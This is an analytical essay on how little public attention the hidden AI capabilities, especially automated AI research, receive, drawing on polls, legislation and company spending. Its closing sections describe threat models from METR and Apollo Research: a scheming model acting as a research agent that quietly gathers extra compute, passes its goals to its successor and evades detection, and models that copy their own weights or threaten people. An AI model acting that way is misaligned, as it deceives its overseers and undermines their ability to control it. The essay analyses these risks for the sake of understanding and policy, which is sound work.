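| Writing a company's code | More than a quarter of new code at Google | 70% to 90% of the code for Anthropic's future models, in early 2026 |
| AI research | Beat experts over two hours, lost to the median engineer over longer periods | Led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |

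Almost a year after Lovely's essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI progress "naturally illegible" in *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025). He was looking after a newborn at the time and seeing AI much as other people do. His town had no robots on its pavements, and social media looked mostly as it always had. When he had a free moment, he asked Anthropic's coding agent to write a predator-prey simulation. In about five minutes, it built something that had taken him several weeks a decade earlier.

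The public couldn't use o3, Lovely's example, when OpenAI announced it, but any paying customer could have run Clark's experiment. Most people lacked the time and curiosity to give the model a hard enough task. Releasing more models would therefore close only part of the gap.

Clark expected that by the summer of 2026 people who worked with the best systems would feel they lived in a parallel world. There were early signs of this. Transformer reported that people in Washington and Westminster were likely to joke about killer robots when they heard talk of AI building better AI, while researchers in San Francisco took it seriously.

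### Vivid examples and dreaded risks

One reason public attention might miss this kind of danger is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as the availability heuristic. In a later study, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Fatal accidents are more likely to make the news than deaths from disease.

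Anyone who has seen a fake video can imagine a worse one. People have no similar example of the harm from automated AI research, because that harm would come from a later model that nobody has built yet.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein applied the idea to whole societies in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). A few people express alarm about a risk. Others take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, and some join in to avoid looking callous. Journalists then cover what their readers are discussing, politicians respond to the coverage, and each response reminds people of the risk. Campaigners can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case. One of the paper's examples is the 1989 American panic over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples.

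Cascades of public alarm can form around real dangers as well as exaggerated ones, so the level of alarm is a poor guide to the size of the risk. But a cascade needs a story that people can repeat, and people are more likely to repeat one about a deepfake of a schoolgirl than one about an AI agent that launched a training run.

Paul Slovic's research suggests that people can also fear dangers they can't easily see. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported that people fear a hazard more when it inspires dread, meaning that it seems uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Their perception also depends on how unfamiliar the hazard is, which includes whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. When members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Automated AI research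 fits almost every item on Slovic's list, so people should find it alarming once they hear of it, even if they have never seen an example.

The two accounts are compatible if dread affects how people answer when a pollster names a risk, and availability affects which risks they think of unprompted. People would then report a lot of fear of an AI catastrophe when asked about it but rarely raise it themselves.

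### What surveys find

Surveys broadly fit that prediction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) named AI as one of their two most important issues.

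In the poll of voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it. Among all voters, about one in 17 put AI in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were apparently hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a leading political issue.

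One explanation is that many of these people do not hold the belief very firmly. The share who report fear of extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. It was 73% when Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but 27% when The Argument asked whether extinction was likely. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. A figure like 73% shows that people do not dismiss the idea, but they may not think about it much.

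Open-ended questions better show what comes to mind. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults that June, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and were then asked why. The most common answer, from 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human skills and connections. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, and 17% mentioned loss of control, or about one in ten of all adults surveyed. Some of the answers about control concerned slow regulation rather than AI acting beyond human control, but the result still suggests that the public notices more than chatbots and fakes. In the same survey, 36% thought people had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it is, and 21% a bigger one.

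AI experts are not simply more worried than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts surveyed between August and October 2024.

| Share who are | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
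| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

These experts had written for or presented at AI conferences, and probably few of them specialised in catastrophic risk. Most of the specific worries listed were also visible ones, such as impersonation and misuse of personal data. The survey did not make the same comparison for weapons or loss of control, so it is good evidence that the public is gloomier than the field, but weak evidence on whether the public worries about the right dangers.

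By 2026 the public had become slightly more negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gathers five surveys based on random samples, all with that result. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio was about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021. Jobs remain a large part of the worry. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

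The newer surveys also cover human control of AI. In early October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Risk researchers worry about both, so the majority view is not obviously mistaken.

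### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics make the opposite complaint to Lovely's, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but didn't lower concern about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

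The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* holds that people who worry about one AI risk usually worry about others too. That seems right for opinions, since a survey respondent can mark "very concerned" for every risk. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and the experiments did not test what editors or politicians do when they have to choose. Nor did the researchers set out to test whether deepfakes distract people from frontier risks, the form of distraction that would matter most here.

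The experiments suggest that describing a catastrophe can raise concern, at least briefly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such descriptions have not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. The researchers found more promise in messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who follow that advice may draw more attention to AI, but much of it will go to capabilities people already notice.

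### GPT-5 and the mathematics results

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users were disappointed. Some missed the warmer tone of GPT-4o, and on the first day a fault in the software that chose between faster and slower versions made the model seem worse than it was. Within a week, the *New Yorker* published Cal Newport's essay *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025).

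METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. Its estimate was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an hour and a half for o3, and nine minutes for GPT-4o. GPT-5's estimate was about 15 times that of GPT-4o, which most free users had been using, but only about 1.5 times that of o3, which paying customers had had since April. OpenAI had spread the improvement since GPT-4 over several releases, so no single one felt like a big advance.

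Ignorance explains only part of the disappointment with GPT-5. The model was roughly on trend, but OpenAI had encouraged people to expect something better, and METR's tests don't measure tone, which many users cared about. Still, it was a mistake to conclude from a weak first impression that progress had stopped. Lovely predicted in June 2024 that GPT-5 would disappoint, then decided in January 2025 that the reasoning behind the prediction was wrong. Both judgements hold up fairly well, because GPT-5 did disappoint people even though the underlying progress continued.

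Mathematics had the opposite effect in the autumn of 2026, at least on people who follow AI closely. An OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

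Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they struggled with school competitions, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

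These results changed minds, while o3's scores had not, because non-experts could tell that the problem was hard. Few people know what a 25% score on FrontierMath means, and almost nobody can follow a proof about fluid flow. But mathematicians had called the Navier–Stokes problem extremely hard long before any AI attempted it, and a person who understands none of the mathematics can understand the prize.

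It is less clear whether mathematics is a good guide to AI research. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mostly wants recipes that work, and a system can find many of them by combining known ideas. This is partly convincing, but training recipes are harder to check than proofs, so AI research could progress more slowly than the comparison suggests.

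Informed opinion has shifted, but people still disagree. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a reader who uses AI at work every day as saying "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) describes a late November debate between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, about how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Both thought that even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

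There is no comparable evidence of a change in the wider public. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, though the second poll came too early to reflect most of the mathematics results.

### Laws on deepfakes and laws on frontier models

If attention drives legislation, visible capabilities should have more laws about them, and those laws should have come earlier. Both are true in the United States. The table shows the situation at the end of 2025, using a count of states by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American politics.

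| | Deepfakes | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| First state law | 2019 | September 2025 |
| States with a law | 47 | 2 (California and New York) |
| Federal law | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | None |

Counting states exaggerates the difference. Only a handful of American companies train frontier models, and most of them are in California, so one state's law can reach nearly all of them. Anyone can make a deepfake anywhere, so prosecutors in each state need their own law. Legislators addressing deepfakes could also extend existing rules on sexual images and election advertising, and they had identifiable victims to protect.

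The gap in dates has other explanations too. In 2019 the best language models could barely write a coherent page, so the lack of a frontier law then wasn't neglect. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong industry opposition. Few companies lobby against bans on sexual deepfakes. In the European Union, the order was reversed. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before its labelling rule for deepfakes was due.

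Still, companies can probably block a law more easily when voters give AI low priority. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A legislator who ignores that majority risks little if hardly anyone in it votes on the issue. Neither party has much to gain by taking it up. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

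### Did 2026 close the gap?

Politicians now discuss the hidden capabilities by name, whereas in early 2026 the subject mostly got laughs. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. In November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Another federal bill, which Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described in July, would make developers assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally.

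Lovely warned that the American government might not act without a "warning shot", such as a disaster or a convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability. The Argument raised a similar fear when discussing its poll, that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue for voters. The events of 2026 partly contradict this. Politicians introduced ambitious bills without a catastrophe, although Quinnipiac's September poll did follow public warnings about rogue AI agents. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and it is still unclear whether such bills will pass without a warning shot.

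Voters acted most directly on 3 November, when 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Data centers, which Clark had named as one of the few physical signs of an otherwise invisible AI economy, were the part of it that people could vote on.

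Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some may also have been voting against AI in general. Having fewer data centers could slow AI research whatever the voters' motives, but developers can often build in another town. A company could also answer most of the complaints by paying for its own power plant, keeping the air clean and recycling its water, and then train the same model.

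## Does investment follow the visible capabilities or the dangerous ones?

Data centers are so expensive that how companies use them is a good guide to their priorities. A popular product could also indirectly speed up more dangerous capabilities by increasing spending on data centers. ChatGPT is a good case to examine because few products have drawn so much money into an industry so quickly.

### From ChatGPT to chips

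OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and announced a rival chatbot in February. Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, agreed in January to invest a further sum, reportedly $10 billion. The money soon reached chip makers. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of 2025, companies and other buyers worldwide had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and by May 2026 yearly spending on chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion.

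ChatGPT was a striking product that drew many users, and its popularity alarmed rivals. Both the popularity and the rivals' alarm brought in capital, which companies spent on chips. They could then use the chips to improve any capability, including ones that no ChatGPT user had asked for. The speed and order of these events strongly suggest that ChatGPT played a substantial part in them.

But ChatGPT didn't cause the whole boom. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and GitHub was selling an AI coding assistant by June 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, three months before ChatGPT came out. Several companies could have built a popular chatbot, and one of them probably would have within a year or two. ChatGPT's own contribution is therefore the investment that came earlier because of it, plus any that would never have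 happened without it, and nobody can measure either very well.

The link between buying chips and developing dangerous capabilities is also weaker than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media, so a chip that someone bought because of ChatGPT may be used to recommend videos on Instagram.

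### The effect as a product of three terms

One can write a product's indirect effect as

extra risk-relevant progress = M × s × p,

where M is the extra money the product attracts, s is the share of that money spent on frontier research, and p is the risk-relevant progress that each dollar of research buys. Because the terms multiply, the effect is small if any one of them is small. M can also be negative, if a product uses up more money than it brings in.

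The share s is the easiest to estimate, because some companies' computing budgets are known. M is only partly known, because revenue and investment appear in company accounts, but M includes only the money that would not have come without the product.

There is no good estimate of p. It depends on what the researchers work on, and the dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration shows how hard it is to divide progress among its causes. It also depends on how scarce chips are. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting an H100 rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling. When supply is that tight, some of the extra money only raises chip prices, and some moves chips from one developer to another. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center and part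 of a second. The deal created no new chips at first, though high prices encourage manufacturers to make more. It could still affect risk if Anthropic is better than xAI at automating research.

### What the computing budgets contain

The table gives the best available figures for how two developers divided their computing bills. The 2025 amounts come from applying the roughly even split found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) to the $16 billion bill given in press reports. The Anthropic row comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

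| Company and period | Total | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $7 billion | About $5 billion | About $2 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $16 billion | About $8 billion | About $8 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | Less than a third |

The share of OpenAI's computing spending that went to research fell from nearly three quarters to about half in a year, but the amount rose by roughly $3 billion. A company can therefore spend more on research computing even as products take a growing share, as long as total spending grows fast enough.

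The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It combined research with training because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter, and they presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would lower the research share.

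Epoch AI also estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which produced the released models. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. The low estimates of 40,000 chips, 90 days and $1.50 an hour give $130 million. The high estimates of 100,000 chips, 165 days and $3 an hour give $1.2 billion. For the other models, it started from estimates of total computation, and for one version of the video generator Sora, the high estimate was a hundred times the low one.

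Despite this uncertainty, final runs were clearly a small part of the total, at around $500 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing on the stock market. Final runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They probably make up a larger share of the calculations performed, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs.

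Most of the research money therefore buys experiments, synthetic training data and models that the company never releases. Coding agents also help researchers run more experiments. But s is only a rough measure of danger, because the same budgets pay for research on voices, pictures and video.

MiniMax's finances offer rare evidence on whether video generation funds other work. Its video generator, Hailuo, brought in about a third of the company's revenue in 2025 and, by Denain and Wu's central estimate, accounted for about 40% of its spending on final training runs. That estimate is very uncertain, and revenue isn't profit, but these figures give no indication that video was subsidising the company's language models.

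### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI had high hopes for video. *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025) introduced a new version of the company's video generator and an app in which people could put themselves into short AI videos and share them. The app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

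By then people were already losing interest. Monthly downloads fell from 3.2 million in November to 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the app had grown to about a million users and then dropped to about 500,000, while costing OpenAI around $1 million a day (repeated in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*). People had downloaded the app more than nine million times by the end of January, so most evidently did not keep using it. If the app still cost $1 million a day when only 500,000 users were left, each user cost OpenAI about $60 a month, three times the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription.

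In late March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut on 26 April, and outside developers were due to lose access in September. The Disney deal ended before either company had paid the other, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

OpenAI's leaders presented the closure as a choice about computing power. A week earlier Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, had told staff that OpenAI was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, as Axios reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Sam Altman loved Sora, but he said in a podcast interview that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Opens Up About Telling CEO of Disney*).

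A company preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to describe a failing product as a strategic sacrifice. Sora was losing users and had drawn complaints about copyright and fake videos of real people. It was also losing its technical lead. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) puts ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou ahead of OpenAI in video by the time Sora closed, and each of them owns a large video platform that supplies training data. These problems could have ended Sora even if chips had been plentiful.

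The closure also freed fewer chips than OpenAI's explanation suggests. At $1 million a day, the app would have cost $365 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models as well, and their cost is unknown. But unless those runs were enormous, ending Sora can't have made much difference to the pace of coding research.

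In terms of the formula, Sora's M was probably negative. It earned little and used scarce chips, and Disney's $1 billion never arrived. Investors didn't seem to need Sora either. Around the time of its shutdown, OpenAI announced that it was raising another $10 billion, which brought its latest funding round to more than $120 billion (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). Sora may have pushed rivals to spend more on video, and xAI and Google did continue their video work. But within OpenAI, Sora, one of the most visible AI products of 2025, seems to have slightly held back the more dangerous work, if it had any effect.

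Sora may return. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt the model for film-makers in exchange for shares, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora at OpenAI. Such a deal could let OpenAI profit from video without building the product itself.

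### What coding brings in

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. Six months later, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Sora was losing money and about to close six months after its launch.

By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion in annualized revenue, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total. Anthropic's full share from coding is higher, because other firms pay to build coding tools on its models. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Reuters did not name them, so it is unclear how much of that revenue came from coding.

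Anthropic's total revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure for a year earlier, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI connects the growth in 2026 to demand for coding and other agentic work. It found less recent data for OpenAI but judged that customers had received the company's coding products well. OpenAI came to this market late. Its president, Greg Brockman, admitted to Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that its models had won programming contests but lagged at messy real-world code, and that the company only became serious about the problem in mid-2025.

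Growth on this scale shifts the funding of research from investors to customers. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion did not cover its computing bill of $7.3 billion, so investors paid for much of the work. In the first half of 2026, revenue was almost twice the computing bill. Serving customers took less than $3 billion of that bill, which left a lot of revenue for research. This is the clearest example of the indirect effect in any of these accounts, and the product behind the growth is itself already part of a route to catastrophe.

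Customers also give Anthropic a reason to keep the research share high. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, it could lose many of its customers within a year and still have to pay for its chips. It expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and it either cannot cancel about 80% of that spending or must pay it regardless of how much it uses. A long pause in research would therefore be very expensive.

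### Does the market find the danger by accident?

These figures suggest that investors first funded the capabilities they could see, such as chat and video, then moved their money to coding when they found it was more profitable. If so, they were seeking profit, and it was a coincidence that the more profitable capabilities were also riskier.

The story is right about coding, but it exaggerates how much changed. OpenAI was already spending far more on research than on serving users in 2024, when most people knew it only for a chatbot. It also hasn't abandoned visible products. One of the two priorities Brockman named was a personal assistant for consumers, and OpenAI kept image generation, which is at least as visible as video. Brockman said this was because the image generator is built on the same technology as the GPT models, whereas Sora belonged to a separate branch that needed its own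 development. Sora's cost and separate technology counted against it, and its visibility seems to have had little to do with the decision.

Businesses pay for coding agents because the agents can do long stretches of skilled work with little supervision, and risk researchers worry about them for the same reason. Profit should therefore give companies an incentive to build dangerous capabilities wherever the danger comes from AI replacing skilled workers. That incentive is much weaker where the dangerous use has no lawful customers, as with biological weapons, although companies that sell AI for drug research may develop some of the same capabilities.

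Automated AI research fits least well with the idea that investment follows the visible capabilities. Outside customers do not buy the agents that run OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI wants a full AI researcher because it would speed up the company's own work, and Altman gave automated researchers as a reason for closing a consumer product. He may have been thinking partly of future products, but OpenAI is pursuing automated research deliberately, and revenue from coding makes it easier to afford.

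Investment has gone to coding and research, while the public mostly worries about other things. People who fear automated research would therefore consider both the money and the attention misdirected.

### What safety research gets

Few companies publish what they spend on AI safety. Anthropic released some figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, and research driven by AI used about 12%, as EconoTimes summarised in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two could overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

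If the 6% share was typical of the first half of the year, Anthropic spent at least $270 million on computing for safety in those six months. That is a lot by the standards of the field. The British government provided £100 million when it set up the taskforce that became AISI in 2023. But computing is a poor measure of safety work, much of which needs people more than chips. The 6% figure also covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

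In July 2023, OpenAI promised a larger share, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team the following May, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so even if OpenAI had kept its promise, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only about 1% of what it had two years later. For safety work to keep pace, a company would have to pledge a share of its current spending.

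### Can early investment make AI safer?

The discussion so far has assumed that money for frontier research raises risk. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, challenged part of this assumption in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He led the Alignment Research Center at the time, and its evaluation team, which later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about what AI agents could do. Christiano thought publishing would significantly reduce risk, even though it might attract investors.

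Part of the case is that people cannot agree on precautions against abilities they don't understand. Christiano also argued that earlier investment in agents would make progress slower later, when the systems were more dangerous. In 2023 agents built on language models were weak, which he thought was largely because hardly anyone had invested in them. He saw easy improvements piling up like "dry tinder", and expected developers to make them all at once when agents became valuable and investment surged. If some of that investment came earlier, developers would use up the easy improvements sooner. He also considered agents that work in steps people can read safer than more powerful models whose reasoning is hidden.

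The reply is that early investment also brings the dangerous systems closer. Suppose that without it, agents would stay weak until 2032 and then become dangerous within a year. With it, they improve gradually from 2026 and become dangerous in 2030. That leaves three fewer years to prepare, but four years with moderately capable agents instead of one. The trade is good if safety researchers learn mainly by studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones, but bad if the slowest part of preparing is passing laws or building institutions, which takes years regardless of what agents can do.

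Christiano accepted in the essay that faster progress on agents would leave less time to react. He was only tentatively positive about improving them, and he advised against speeding them up on purpose as a way to make AI safer.

Events since 2023 support the argument about money better than the argument about progress. Spending on AI chips and data centers is now close to 1% of the world's output and takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. It can't grow many times larger again unless AI transforms the economy, so a sudden rush of money is less of a threat than it was. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' growth to slow. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the world made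 chips.

But the same spending has also built up a stock of chips that a new method could use at once. A developer that learns how to automate research in 2027 could run it from the first day on many times more chips than it could have in 2023. If research depends as heavily on experiments as some economists of AI think, those chips could make the jump in capabilities bigger. Progress also hasn't slowed so far. It sped up in 2024 and again, at least at Anthropic, in late 2025. This is only weak evidence against Christiano, who expected the slowdown to come later, but some sign of it by now would strengthen his argument.

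The argument is also stronger for publishing test results than for launching products. METR's report that Anthropic's pace had doubled gave governments information they could act on, while investors looking for a reason to buy chips had already seen the company's revenue.

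## What happens when important progress stays inside companies?

METR could measure Anthropic's pace because the company shared scores for models that nobody outside it could use. Most people who study AI see only what a developer has released. How much they miss depends on the internal-public gap, which is the difference in time or ability between a company's best internal model and its best released one.

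### Why keep the best model inside?

A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and faster research helps a company stay ahead of its rivals. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research argued that this would tempt companies to offer less to customers. Some advanced systems might only ever be used inside the company that built them.

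A release also helps rivals, who learn what is possible and can train their own models on the new model's answers. Even publishing a chart can help them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the company's training progress in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

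Companies sometimes hold a model back because criminals would want it. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

A model can also be too big to sell widely. Training occupies chips for a few months, but serving hundreds of millions of users occupies them for as long as the model is on sale, and the largest models need the newest machines to run efficiently. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that OpenAI needs a coming generation of Nvidia machines to serve models at the next level of scale to all its users, and doesn't expect most of those machines to be in place until 2029. A company with too few of them could still run such a model for a few thousand employees.

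But companies have a financial incentive to release their models. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from recent models. Apollo's prediction has only partly come true. Companies kept releasing models throughout 2026, but Anthropic reserved its least restricted versions for people it had vetted.

### Dangers that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Safety testing has traditionally come just before release, which makes sense for cars and toys because they mostly hurt their users and people nearby.

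One danger is that someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The thief would then have the model without the company's filters. A company can withdraw a product or tell its staff to stop using a model, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. This risk starts with training, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent it.

Insiders could also misuse the model. Employees may have access to a version that refuses fewer requests, has more computing power and can reach more of the company's systems. METR doubted that society would want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a system. Secrecy also makes it easier to gather power, because courts and legislatures cannot object to a plan they don't know about. Apollo Research warned that a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself could gain enough power to disrupt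 democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

A misaligned model might do harm even if no person misuses it. METR's examples include sabotaging research, copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control, and persuading or threatening people into helping. This could happen during training, before the developer has deployed the model even to its own staff. The breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 is a mild example of trouble before deployment. According to dprkay, it happened on 19 July, while the agents were taking evaluations called ExploitGym.

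Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also claims that the types of misalignment it covers are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company.

### Apollo's scheming researcher

One of Apollo's scenarios starts with a company that has unknowingly trained a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model behaves well in testing. The company then uses it for AI research, and perhaps replaces some safety researchers with it.

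A model working as a research agent has to read and change code, run experiments and request computing power, so its job lets it gather access and resources without doing anything that looks out of place. If it asked for 2% more computing power than its experiments need, a supervisor would struggle to tell the excess from ordinary waste. If the model also helps to train or test its successor, it could pass on its goals or overlook signs of them. The company would then have less chance of catching the successor, which is more capable and gets more responsibility.

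Each step could fail. The model would need goals that stay stable across thousands of copies, and every copy would have to avoid an obvious slip. The company can search its records for suspicious behaviour and set traps. But if the scenario began, outsiders would have little chance of stopping it, because they would not know that the model existed.

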